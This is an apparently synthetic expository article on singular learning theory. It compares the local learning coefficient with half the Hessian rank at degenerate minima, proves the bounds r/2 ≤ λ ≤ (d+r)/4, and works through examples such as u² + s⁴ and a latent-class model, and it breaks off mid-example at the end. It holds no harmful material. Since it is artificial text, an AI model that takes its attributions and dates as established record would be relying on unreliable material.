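# The local learning coefficient and half the Hessian rank at degenerate minima

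## The Hessian and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the region of nearly optimal parameters around a minimum of a statistical model's loss shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" gets stricter. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known case. Watanabe's original quantity described a whole parameter space, and Lau, Furman and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Mathematicians also call λ the local real log canonical threshold.

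Half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, takes less compute to calculate than the local learning coefficient. Both are meant to measure how many parameters matter at a minimum. They often agree, and when they differ, the cause is a feature of the loss that second derivatives don't capture.

### Loss, minima and the Hessian

A model has d parameters, which are adjustable numbers collected in a list w. The loss L(w) measures how bad the model's predictions are at w, averaged over the distribution the data come from. A minimum is a parameter setting where the loss is no higher than at any nearby setting. The excess loss K(w) is the loss at w minus the loss at the minimum under study, so it is zero at that minimum and non-negative near it.

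Suppose two small models are fitted to data that follow y = x plus noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the average squared error. The first model predicts ax + b. The noise adds the same amount to the loss at every parameter setting, so it drops out of the excess loss, which is K = (a − 1)² + b². The only minimum is a = 1, b = 0. The second model predicts (a + b)x, so its two slopes affect the prediction only through their sum. Its excess loss is K = (a + b − 1)², and every point on the line a + b = 1 is a minimum. One such point is a = b = ½.

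The Hessian H is a d-by-d matrix whose (i, j) entry is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. First derivatives vanish at a minimum, so the Hessian gives the leading approximation to how the loss rises nearby. It has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue is the second derivative of the loss in that direction. No eigenvalue can be negative at a minimum. The Hessian rank r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

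For the first model, the rows of H are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so both eigenvalues are 2 and r = 2. For the second model, both rows are (2, 2). The eigenvalue is 4 in the direction that raises a and b equally, and 0 in the direction that raises a and lowers b equally, so r = 1.

A direction with zero second derivative is a flat direction, and a minimum with at least one zero eigenvalue (so r < d) is a degenerate minimum. The loss can still rise along a flat direction, as t⁴ does on both sides of t = 0. A dead direction meets a stricter condition, since it is a coordinate that one can vary near the minimum without changing the loss at all. In the second model the flat direction is also dead, because a change in a can be offset by a change in b that keeps every prediction the same. Many of the problems with half the Hessian rank come from assuming that flat directions are always dead.

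### The volume law

Fix a small ball around the minimum and a tolerance ε > 0. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters in the ball with excess loss below ε. With two parameters, this volume is an area.

In the first model, the condition (a − 1)² + b² < ε describes a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. In the second, rotating the coordinates to s = (a + b − 1)/√2 and t = (a − b)/√2 gives K = 2s², which doesn't depend on t. The low-loss set is therefore a strip around the line s = 0 with half-width √(ε/2), and it is as long as the neighbourhood allows. If t runs from −1 to 1, the area is 2√2 · √ε. (Using a square neighbourhood instead of a ball changes only constants.)

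| Tolerance ε | Area for ax + b | Area for (a + b)x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 0.283 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.0283 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.00283 |

The tolerance ε falls by a factor of 100 from each row to the next. The first area falls 100-fold each time and the second falls 10-fold. The local learning coefficients of the two minima are the corresponding exponents of ε, 1 and ½.

Watanabe proved that a law of this kind holds at every minimum of an analytic loss (one that equals its own Taylor series nearby), however complicated the shape of the low-loss set. As ε goes to zero,

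V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient and the whole number m ≥ 1 is the multiplicity. The ball has to be small, because another minimum inside it with a smaller exponent would end up supplying most of the volume.

The multiplicity m is 1 in both examples, so the logarithmic factor disappears. When m is 2 or more, the volume shrinks a little more slowly than ε^λ. With λ = ½ and m = 2, cutting ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the power term by 1/10 and the logarithmic factor by 6/4, so the volume falls about 6.7-fold instead of 10-fold. As ε tends to 0, log V(ε) / log ε still tends to λ for any m, and Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, interprets this limit as a generalised dimension.

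Lau and colleagues also translate λ into bits of information. Smaller regions of parameter space take more bits to specify, and when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance adds λ bits. That is one bit for the model ax + b and half a bit for (a + b)x.

A second definition of λ gives the same number. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, integrate K(w)^s over a small ball, treat the result as a function of s, and extend it to negative s. The function blows up at certain negative values of s, and λ is the distance from zero to the nearest of them. For K = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the integral is 2/(2s + 1), which blows up at s = −½. So λ = ½, the same value that counting volume gives.

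### The quadratic bowl

At a non-degenerate minimum all d eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, … are positive. In coordinates u₁, u₂, … along the eigenvectors, the excess loss is, to second order,

K ≈ ½ (μ₁u₁² + μ₂u₂² + …), with one term for each of the d parameters.

The set where this quadratic form is below ε is an ellipsoid with half-width √(2ε/μᵢ) along the i-th axis. Its volume is a constant times the product of the d half-widths. Each half-width contributes a factor of √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H), where det H is the product of the eigenvalues μᵢ. Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1.

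Doubling one eigenvalue makes the ellipsoid thinner in one direction by a factor of √2 at every tolerance. This reduces V(ε) by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent, so λ depends on the number of constrained directions, but not on how tightly the loss constrains each one.

The terms left out of the approximation are negligible for small ε. Inside the ellipsoid every coordinate has size at most of order √ε, so the cubic terms are at most of order ε^(3/2), which is much smaller than ε. This step requires every direction to be curved. Along a flat direction, no quadratic term keeps the parameters within order √ε of the minimum, and the neglected terms may be the only ones that limit how far the low-loss set extends. The formula also fails when a direction is flat. As Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*, det H is then zero and the second-order expansion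 no longer determines the volume.

If K is a sum of squares in r coordinates and doesn't depend on the other d − r, which are called dead, then λ is half the Hessian rank, r/2. The low-loss set is an r-dimensional ellipsoid extended along the dead coordinates to the edge of the neighbourhood. Extending it multiplies the volume by a factor that doesn't depend on ε, so the dead directions add nothing to the exponent. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call this case "minimally singular" and describe r as the number of effective parameters near the minimum. For example, the model (a + b)x has two parameters but depends only on their sum, so it has one effective parameter.

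### What λ does in Bayesian statistics

Low-loss volume matters in Bayesian statistics because a Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings instead of picking one. It starts from a prior density and multiplies the density at w by the probability that the model at w assigns to the n observed data points. If the loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to each data point, this factor is exp(−nL(w)), where L is now the average loss over the sample. A neighbourhood's free energy is minus the logarithm of the total obtained by integrating the weighted density over that neighbourhood. Lower free energy means more posterior probability (probability after seeing the data).

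For large n, the free energy of the neighbourhood of a minimum is

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L is the loss at the minimum. A rough argument shows where the terms come from. Once the common factor exp(−nL) comes out, the remaining factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. The total weight is then roughly exp(−nL) times the volume V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives exp(−nL) · c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of that is the formula, up to a constant. The argument ignores the random difference between the sample loss and its long-run average. Watanabe deals with that difference properly, under a condition that holds whenever some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution, and finds that it adds only a random term that doesn't grow with n.

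Suppose two minima have equal loss and multiplicity, but their local learning coefficients λ differ by ½. With a million data points, log n is about 13.8, so their free energies differ by about 6.9, and the minimum with the smaller λ gets about a thousand times as much posterior probability, ignoring constant terms. A small difference in loss can reverse this preference as n grows. If the minimum with the larger λ has a loss lower by 0.00001, then at a hundred thousand data points the lower loss reduces its free energy by 1, while the larger λ adds about 5.8, so it is still less probable. At a million data points the reduction is 10 and the addition is 6.9, which makes it the more probable minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes such a switch at a critical sample size as a first-order phase transition.

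The reading of 2λ as an effective number of parameters comes from comparing this formula with the Bayesian information criterion, an older, standard score for choosing between models. That score is nL + (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds ½ log n. Its derivation assumes a quadratic bowl. At a degenerate minimum the correct penalty is λ log n, so 2λ replaces d, and the difference can be large. Murfet and colleagues observe that the older criterion would almost never favor a deep network, because d is so big, but that this argument fails because deep networks don't meet the criterion's assumptions.

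Prediction error also supports reading 2λ as an effective parameter count. When the model can match the truth, the expected error of the Bayesian prediction, beyond the unavoidable part, is λ/n to leading order. For a regular model (one with a single, non-degenerate optimum) with d parameters, this is d/(2n). A degenerate model with coefficient λ therefore predicts as well, to leading order, as a regular model with 2λ parameters. This count needn't be a whole number, but Murfet and colleagues argue that it is still the only geometrically meaningful one.

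### The second-order estimate

Computing λ exactly is hard, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call it intractable in general. The general method, resolution of singularities, requires finding new coordinates in which the excess loss becomes a product of powers. The alternatives are to estimate λ by random sampling or to use a simpler quantity instead.

The simpler option is to keep only the quadratic part of the loss. Exponents add when the excess loss is a sum of functions of separate parameters. Each curved direction contributes ½, so r of them contribute r/2. This second-order estimate needs only linear algebra, because r is the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum.

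Hessian eigenvalues by themselves are a poor measure of complexity because they depend on the units of the parameters. Rescaling a parameter by a factor of 10 changes its second derivative by a factor of 100. The rank avoids this problem, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates with derivative matrix J turns the Hessian H at a minimum into JᵀHJ, which has the same rank. Lau and colleagues proved that such a change also leaves λ the same, so neither λ nor half the rank depends on how the model is parameterized.

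Muta and Imaizumi connect the rank r to two established measures of effective dimension. The first is MacKay's, which adds up μ/(μ + α) over the eigenvalues μ, for a chosen cutoff α > 0. An eigenvalue far above the cutoff adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one far below it adds nearly 0. The sum never exceeds r and approaches r as α goes to zero.

The second is the rank of the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small parameter changes. Its entries are averages of products of first derivatives of log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the data. In general it differs from the Hessian. The two are equal at a minimum when the loss is a log loss and the model matches the truth there. With a single parameter the reason fits in one line:

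−(log p)″ = ((log p)′)² − p″/p

Averaged over the data, the left side is the Hessian and the first term on the right is the Fisher information. If p is the true distribution, the average of p″/p is zero, because it equals the sum (or integral) of p″ over all possible data. That sum is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1. The same calculation works entry by entry for matrices. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, uses this equality between the Hessian and the Fisher information to work with the rank of the Fisher matrix. The equality also holds for squared error, up to a constant factor, if the noise is Gaussian with fixed variance.

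The equality also means that the Fisher information along a flat direction is zero. This information is the average squared first derivative of log p along that direction, so the derivative must be zero for essentially all data. A flat direction is therefore one along which no prediction changes to first order, and r counts the independent ways predictions can change to first order.

Setting λ = r/2 assumes that flat directions contribute nothing to λ, which is right for dead directions but may be wrong for others. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) describes two ways the estimate can fail: the loss may rise as a fourth power in some direction, or the set of minima may cross itself. In both cases the loss still limits movement along the flat directions, but r/2 omits this limit, so λ can be larger than r/2 but never smaller.

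## Why the coefficient is at least half the Hessian rank

At any minimum of an analytic loss with d parameters and Hessian rank r,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4 ≤ d/2.

For example, with 100 parameters and a Hessian of rank 60, λ lies between 30 and 40, which is below half the parameter count of 50. The proof uses new coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of r squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other d − r coordinates. The remainder can't be negative near a minimum, which gives the lower bound, and it has no terms below fourth order, which gives the upper bound.

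### Separating the curved directions from the flat ones

We place the minimum at the origin and rotate the parameters so that the axes lie along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. We write x for the r coordinates along curved directions and v for the d − r coordinates along flat ones. The Hessian of K at the origin then has an r-by-r block Λ for x, with positive eigenvalues, and zeros everywhere else.

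Now hold v at some small value and treat K as a function of x alone. Because Λ is invertible, the implicit function theorem applies: near the origin, exactly one value of x makes the derivatives of K with respect to x vanish. Call it σ(v). The loss still curves upward in x there, so σ(v) is the lowest point of that slice. As v varies, the points (σ(v), v) trace out the floor of a valley, and the loss along the floor is the residual term

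h(v) = K(σ(v), v).

Next, measure x from the valley floor by setting y = x − σ(v). For fixed v the slope of K at y = 0 is zero, so Taylor's formula with its exact remainder gives

K = h(v) + yᵀB(y, v)y,

where B is a weighted integral of the second derivatives of K in x, taken along the segment from the valley floor to the point. At the origin B equals Λ/2. It varies continuously, so its eigenvalues stay positive nearby and it has an invertible square root √B. With u = √B y,

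K = |u|² + h(v),

where |u|² means u₁² + … + u_r². This is the splitting lemma. Muta and Imaizumi prove it for losses with three continuous derivatives, and they note that the change of coordinates can be analytic when the loss is.

The residual term h is never negative, because its values are values of K. It also has no quadratic part. Differentiating the equation that defines σ shows that, at the origin, Λσ′(0) plus the mixed second derivatives of K in x and v equals zero. The mixed derivatives vanish after the rotation, so σ′(0) = 0. The valley floor x = σ(v) is therefore tangent to the flat directions at the origin, and σ(v) is of order |v|². Replacing x = 0 with x = σ(v) changes K only at fourth order and beyond, so h agrees up to third order with K(0, v), the loss along the flat axes, which has no quadratic part.

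The loss along the flat axis can differ from h at fourth order. Suppose the data are pure noise and a model predicts (a − b²)x, where x again has mean 0 and variance 1. The excess loss is (a − b²)², and its Hessian at a = b = 0 has eigenvalues 2 and 0, with b as the flat coordinate. Along the b-axis the loss is b⁴, but the valley floor is the parabola a = b², where the loss is zero, so h = 0. The set with excess loss at most ε is a strip around this parabola, with width 2√ε in the a direction. If b runs from −1 to 1, the strip's area is 4√ε, so λ = ½ = r/2. Using b⁴ in place of h would have given λ = ¾.

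### The lower bound

Smooth invertible changes of coordinates do not affect λ. In a small enough neighbourhood, they scale volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can change the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent. So λ is the same for |u|² + h(v) as for the original loss.

Since h is non-negative, any point with K < ε also has |u|² < ε. The low-loss set therefore fits inside a ball of radius √ε in the u coordinates, extended along v to the edge of the neighbourhood. That region has volume proportional to ε^(r/2), so the low-loss volume shrinks at least that fast as ε goes to zero, which gives λ ≥ r/2.

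Higher-order terms with a negative sign, such as −2ab² in the example above, bend the valley but don't widen the low-loss set beyond what the quadratic part allows. In coordinates that follow the bend, the only term besides the quadratic part is h, which can't be negative because the point is a minimum. The argument doesn't depend on anything else about the model, so the bound also holds at local minima whose loss is higher than the best achievable.

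An exact formula comes from the rule that exponents add over separate blocks of parameters. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the rule with the integral of exp(−nK), which for large n behaves like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). If K is f(u) + g(v), the exponential is a product and the integral factors into one part for u and one for v. Taking logarithms, the exponents of f and g add, and the multiplicity of the sum is the two multiplicities added together, minus 1. The block |u|² has exponent r/2 and multiplicity 1. Writing λ(h) for the exponent of the residual term,

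λ = r/2 + λ(h),

and m is the multiplicity of h. When h is identically zero, λ(h) is 0.

### The upper bound

Suppose the cubic part of h were non-zero in some direction v. Moving a distance t along v would then change h by a non-zero multiple of t³, plus terms of order t⁴ that are negligible for small t. Since t³ changes sign with t, h would be negative on one side of the minimum, which is impossible. So h begins at fourth order or later, and near the origin h(v) ≤ C|v|⁴ for some constant C.

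Consider the points with |u|² < ε/2 and |v|⁴ < ε/(2C). All of them have K < ε. The u coordinates range over a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/2) and the v coordinates over one of radius proportional to ε^(1/4), so together they fill a volume proportional to

ε^(r/2) · ε^((d−r)/4) = ε^((d+r)/4).

This lower bound on the size of the low-loss set implies that λ ≤ (d + r)/4, where d is the number of parameters and r is the rank of the Hessian. Each curved direction contributes exactly ½ to λ, and the flat directions contribute at most ¼ each on average. The loss u² + s⁴ attains this bound, with λ = ¾.

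One consequence is that λ equals d/2 only at non-degenerate minima. A single zero eigenvalue already brings it down by at least ¼.

Knowing the leading order of h can tighten the bound. The argument that rules out a cubic part rules out any odd leading order, so if h is non-zero, its leading order is some even number 2k. The same volume estimate then gives λ(h) ≤ (d − r)/(2k), which is 1/6 per flat direction when h begins at sixth order. Here 2k is the order of h, measured along the valley floor, which can differ from the order of the loss along the flat axes. For example, the loss (a − b²)² equals b⁴ along the flat b-axis, but its h is zero because the loss vanishes along the valley floor a = b².

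Dead coordinates also tighten the upper bound. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies networks whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power. Scaling up a hidden unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to compensate leaves such a network's function unchanged. In suitable coordinates, each independent rescaling is a dead coordinate, as long as no rescaling leaves the parameters unchanged. Dead coordinates add nothing to λ, so the bound holds with d reduced by their number. With 100 parameters, rank 60 and 20 independent rescalings, the upper bound falls from 40 to (80 + 60)/4 = 35. With 40 rescalings it falls to 30, which equals the lower bound of half the rank, so λ is exactly 30.

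### When the coefficient equals half the rank

For an analytic loss, λ = r/2 exactly when h is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum.

If h is zero there, K is |u|² and λ = r/2. Conversely, suppose h isn't identically zero. A non-zero analytic function vanishes only on a set of volume zero, so the volume where h < ε tends to zero with ε. By the volume law, this volume behaves like ε^λ(h) times a non-negative power of log(1/ε), which tends to zero only if λ(h) > 0. Hence λ > r/2. Lin reaches the same conclusion from resolution of singularities, and also finds that the exponent is always rational.

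The excess over r/2 can be arbitrarily small. For example, a residual term s²⁰ adds only 1/20, although it makes the minimum isolated in that direction.

The condition can fail if h isn't analytic. Take h(s) = exp(−1/s²), with h(0) = 0. It has derivatives of every order, all zero at s = 0, but h is positive everywhere else. It is below ε when |s| < 1/√log(1/ε), an interval that shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. The exponent is therefore 0, and λ = r/2 even though h isn't identically zero.

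Geometrically, h vanishes identically near the point exactly when the nearby minima form a smooth surface of dimension d − r. K is zero only where u = 0 and h(v) = 0, so if h vanishes identically, the nearby minima are the whole set u = 0, which is such a surface. Conversely, if the nearby minima form a smooth surface of dimension d − r, that surface lies inside the set u = 0, which has the same dimension, so the two coincide near the point and h is zero. To establish λ = r/2, it is therefore enough to find a smooth family of minima with as many dimensions as the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Smoothness alone does not suffice, because the only minimum of s⁴ is a single point, which is a smooth set of dimension 0, while the Hessian there has one zero eigenvalue.

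Graziani gives a sufficient condition for λ to be k/2 and m to be 1, where k is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes alter the network's function to first order. The condition is that k is the same at every parameter setting near the minimum, including settings that aren't minima. A model that predicts s² when the truth is 0 fails this condition, because the derivative of s² is zero at s = 0 and non-zero everywhere around it.

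The set of functions a network can compute may have singular points, for instance where two sheets of it cross. A crossing alone does not lower λ, because λ depends on the neighborhood of an individual parameter setting, and each setting belongs to one sheet. For one polynomial network with eight parameters left after removing the rescalings, λ is 4 at such a singular point, the same as at a typical function.

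### A limit from neighbouring minima

Neighbouring minima, meaning points arbitrarily close to the minimum under study with the same loss, give a different upper limit. Let w₀ be the minimum under study and take a ball around it small enough that the volume law holds with exponent λ(w₀). Muta and Imaizumi show that such a ball exists and that every smaller one gives the same exponent. Let w₁ be another minimum inside it, and draw a smaller ball around w₁ that stays within the first. The low-loss volume in the smaller ball can't exceed that in the larger one. For small ε this is possible only if

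λ(w₀) ≤ λ(w₁).

So λ at a minimum is never higher than at nearby points. Lin gives the more general result that the exponent for a region is the smallest of the exponents at its points.

If the neighbour w₁ satisfies the equality condition, λ(w₁) is half its own Hessian rank r₁, and then

r₀/2 ≤ λ(w₀) ≤ r₁/2,

where r₀ is the rank at w₀. The rank, too, can only drop on passing from neighbours to a special point, because positive eigenvalues stay positive under a small enough move. At a crossing such as ab = 0, which is the set of minima for two weights multiplied together, λ sits between the reduced rank at the crossing and the larger rank around it.

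For the loss K = x²(y² + z²), λ at the origin is above half the Hessian rank there but below half the rank at some nearby minima. The minima are the plane x = 0 and the line y = z = 0, which meet at the origin. Elsewhere on the plane the rank is 1 and λ is ½, and elsewhere on the line the rank is 2 and λ is 1. At the origin all second derivatives vanish, so the rank is 0. We can find λ there from the integral of K^s, which is a product of one factor for x and one for y and z. As s decreases from 0, the x factor first diverges at s = −½ and the other at s = −1. The product diverges as soon as either factor does, so λ = ½. Lin's general rule is that the exponent of a product of functions in separate variables is the smaller of their two exponents, and that the multiplicities add when the exponents are equal.

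The limit r₁/2 requires the neighbour's rank to equal d minus the dimension of the surface it lies on, which is the equality condition again. A smooth surface alone isn't enough. Graziani considers a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, which computes b(ax)^k for some k ≥ 2. If the target is the zero function, K is a constant times b²a^(2k). The minima near a point with a = 0 and b ≠ 0 form a straight line, but the Hessian there is zero because the loss rises only as a^(2k). Half the rank at these neighbours of the origin is therefore 0, while λ is 1/(2k) both there and at the origin.

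### Two kinds of minimum in one statistical model

Lin (2011), in *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*, works out the coefficient for a model in which both cases occur. The data classify 132 people with schizophrenia by how often relatives visited them and by recovery time, with three levels of each. The model assumes two unobserved groups that make up shares t and 1 − t of the patients. Visits and recovery time are independent within each group, so the probability of visit level i and time level j is

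t aᵢbⱼ + (1 − t) a′ᵢb′ⱼ.

The entries in each of the four lists a, b, a′ and b′ sum to 1, so each list has two free entries. Adding t gives d = 9.

The first case is a minimum away from the boundary where the groups differ in both respects, so a ≠ a′ and b ≠ b′. Lin finds coordinates in which K lies between two constant multiples of a sum of seven squares. The Hessian therefore has rank r = 7, and λ = 7/2 because constant multiples don't affect λ. The sum doesn't involve the other two coordinates, so λ equals its lower bound r/2.

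The difference from d/2 = 9/2 is large enough to see in the data. An exact calculation puts the free energy at 273.2. The formula with λ = 7/2 gives 275.9, while the Bayesian information criterion, which uses 9/2, gives 280.8. (Both formulas leave out a constant term.)

Now take a minimum where the two groups coincide, with a = a′, b = b′ and t strictly between 0 and 1. Up to constant multiples, K is now a sum of four squares plus

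(α₁² + α₂²)(β₁² + β₂²),

where α records changes in one group's visit probabilities and β changes in the other group's recovery-time probabilities. The coordinate t is dead. The rank is 4, so half of it is 2. Each bracket has exponent 1, so by the product rule their product has exponent 1 and multiplicity 2. In total λ = 2 + 1 = 3 and m = 2, matching the values that Lin lists.

The upper limit (d + r)/4 is 3¼ with all nine parameters and 3 without the dead coordinate t. The limit from neighbours also gives λ ≤ 3. If the two groups' visit probabilities move apart while their weighted average stays fixed, the predicted table doesn't change, so these neighbouring settings are also minima. They have rank 6 and satisfy the equality condition, which gives the limit.

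### What the coefficient can and cannot fall below

| Number to compare with λ | Origin of x²(y² + z²), λ = ½ | Coinciding groups, λ = 3 | Can λ be lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Hessian rank at the same minimum | 0 | 2 | No |
| Half the Hessian rank at neighbouring minima | ½ on the plane, 1 on the line | 3 | Yes |
| (d + r)/4 | ¾ | 3¼ | Yes |
| Half the parameter count | 1½ | 4½ | Yes |

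Higher-order structure in the loss can only raise λ above half the Hessian rank at the minimum. The inequality is easy to reverse by mistake because λ falls as a minimum becomes more degenerate, but the Hessian rank falls too. Graziani, for instance, describes λ as smaller the more singular the model is, which is correct when λ is compared with half the number of parameters.

An estimate of λ can also fall below half the rank if it is made at a tolerance ε that isn't small enough. Let K = x² + 10⁻⁸s², with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Both Hessian eigenvalues are positive, so r = 2 and λ = 1. For ε between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, the second term is too small to limit s, and the low-loss area is close to 4√ε, so an estimate made in that range would be ½. The area begins to shrink in proportion to ε only once ε is below about 10⁻⁸. The lower bound still holds, because it concerns the limit as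 ε goes to zero. The estimate of ½ equals half the rank if eigenvalues as small as 10⁻⁸ are also counted as zero when computing the rank.

### Who proved the bounds

Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* gives the upper bound λ ≤ d/2. The sharper bound λ ≤ (d + r)/4 is a corollary in Lin's spring 2011 thesis. It is easy to overlook because Lin states it as a bound of (d + r)/2 on a threshold equal to 2λ, and uses r for the rank of a matrix of first derivatives.

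Lin's proof assumes that K lies between constant multiples of a sum of squares f₁² + f₂² + …, where the f's are analytic functions that vanish at the minimum. For a model of discrete data, the f's can be the errors in the predicted probabilities. The matrix of their first derivatives has the same rank r as the Hessian of K. After a linear change of coordinates, only r coordinates appear in the first-order terms of the f's, and the rest appear only in higher-order terms. If the first r coordinates have size ε^(1/2) and the others ε^(1/4), every f is at most of order ε^(1/2) and K is at most of order ε. This gives the same low-loss region as before. The argument using the splitting lemma is slightly more general because it doesn't need a sum of squares.

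Lucius Bushnaq proved the upper bound independently in August 2024 by adapting Watanabe's proof for d/2. He had not found the bound in the literature. His first version gave a weaker bound, r/2 + (d − r)/3, which a cubic term in the flat directions would allow. Dmitry Vaintrob then noticed that the 3 in the denominator could be replaced by 4. Lin's thesis predates this work by 13 years. The corollary also appears in the 2017 journal version of Lin's paper, which Graziani cited for it in November 2026.

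The origin of the lower bound is less clear. Bushnaq already treated it as known in 2024, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues sketched the idea in an appendix to a 2025 paper on attention heads. In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi published a full proof for every local minimum of an analytic expected loss, crediting that sketch. Their theorem does not cover networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero.

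## A minimum with one quartic direction

The loss K = u² + s⁴ has its minimum at u = s = 0, where the Hessian eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The Hessian has rank 1, so half the rank is ½, while half the parameter count is 1. The loss still increases along the zero-eigenvalue direction s, as s⁴. This quartic term doesn't change the Hessian at the minimum, but it raises the local learning coefficient λ from ½ to ¾.

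### The area of the low-loss set

Rescaling the coordinates gives the exponent. Put u = ε^(1/2) U and s = ε^(1/4) S, so that u² + s⁴ = ε(U² + S⁴). In the new coordinates the low-loss set is the region U² + S⁴ < 1 at every tolerance, and that region has an area of about 3.50. Going back to u and s multiplies the area by ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4), so

V(ε) ≈ 3.50 ε^(3/4).

Hence λ = ¾, with multiplicity 1.

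| Loss | λ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u², with s between −1 and 1 | ½ | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| u² + s⁴ | ¾ | 0.0035 | 0.0000035 |
| u² + s² | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 |

The losses u² and u² + s⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, but the quartic term shrinks the area where the loss is below ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴, it keeps s within 0.1 of the minimum, which makes the area 11 times smaller than for u². At ε = 10⁻⁸, it keeps s within 0.01, and the area is 114 times smaller. The ratio grows without limit as ε falls, so no constant factor can correct the second-order estimate.

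Half the Hessian rank gives a free energy term of ½ log n where the correct term is ¾ log n. At a million data points, the difference is about 3.5 nats (units of natural logarithm). Suppose two minima have equal losses, one with K = u² + s⁴ and the other with K = u² and s dead. Half the Hessian rank is ½ at both, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the one with the dead direction has more posterior mass by a factor of about n^(1/4), or 32. (Integrating exp(−nK) exactly, with s between −1 and 1, gives 35.) The Bayesian information criterion, which uses d/2 = 1, overestimates the free energy of the quartic minimum by the same 3.5 nats. These errors add up over directions, so for a model with a thousand quartic directions the error would be about 3,450 nats.

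### Other even powers

The same rescaling works for any sum of even powers. Let K be a sum of r squares plus terms s_j^(2a_j), where each a_j is a whole number of 2 or more, with any number of dead coordinates besides. Each s_j then ranges over a width proportional to ε^(1/(2a_j)), and multiplying the widths gives

λ = r/2 + Σ 1/(2a_j).

A quartic direction adds ¼ to the local learning coefficient, a sixth power adds ⅙ and an eighth power adds ⅛. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, proves this rule for any analytic loss K that lies between two positive constant multiples of a sum f of such powers. If cf ≤ K ≤ Cf, the set where K < ε contains the set where f < ε/C and lies inside the set where f < ε/c. The volumes of the two sets defined by f shrink with the same exponent as ε → 0, so the volume of the set where K < ε does too.

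Higher powers of s add less to λ because they are flatter near zero, so s can vary more before the loss exceeds ε. The loss u² + s⁶ has λ = ⅔, and its area at ε = 10⁻⁴ is 0.0078, more than twice the area for u² + s⁴. Lžičař uses these two losses to show that minima with equal Hessian rank can have different coefficients. At a million data points, the gap of 1/12 between ¾ and ⅔ makes a difference of about 1.2 nats.

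The powers along the axes are not always enough to find λ, because a mixed term can matter too. Take K = u² + cus² + s⁴. In the low-loss set u and s² are both of order √ε, so the term cus² is of order ε, the same as the other two. Completing the square gives

K = (u + cs²/2)² + (1 − c²/4)s⁴.

For c strictly between −2 and 2, a quartic term remains after completing the square in u, and λ = ¾. Adding a term such as us³ doesn't change this value, because the term is of order ε^(5/4) where K is of order ε. At c = 2 the quartic term vanishes, K = (u + s²)² is minimized along the whole curve u = −s², and λ = ½.

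### Dead, duplicated and protected directions

Lžičař studies models that make identical predictions but respond differently to changes in their parameters, and distinguishes three ways a zero Hessian eigenvalue can arise. The analysis uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, so such shifts can be ignored. Near a target that gives every answer a positive probability, the excess loss is then quadratic, to leading order, in the changes to the logits. If a parameter first changes the logits at order a, the excess loss therefore has order 2a in that parameter.

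A dead coordinate never changes the logits and adds nothing to λ. Duplicated parameters affect the logits only through their sum, like the two slopes in (u + v)x, so together they add ½. A protected coordinate changes the logits only at some order a ≥ 2, so small errors in it have little effect, and it adds 1/(2a) to λ.

For example, a model with parameters u, v₁, v₂, s and t might have

K = u² + (v₁ + v₂)² + s⁴.

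The Hessian has rank 2 and three zero eigenvalues: one for the dead coordinate t, one for the difference v₁ − v₂, and one for the protected coordinate s. Half the rank contributes 1 to λ, s contributes ¼, and the other two directions contribute nothing, so λ = 5/4. Because all three eigenvalues are zero, distinguishing s from the dead directions requires higher derivatives or finite steps.

Logits that vary as (u, s²) and logits that vary as (u, s³) give losses comparable to u² + s⁴ and u² + s⁶. To first order, parameter changes can alter the predictions in the same ways in both models. At a minimum where the model matches its target, the Hessian rank depends only on these first-order changes, so it is 1 for both.

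### A squared weight

The simplest model with a quartic minimum multiplies its input by the square of a weight. Suppose it predicts w²x + b, the data are pure noise, and x has mean 0 and variance 1. The excess loss is

K = b² + w⁴,

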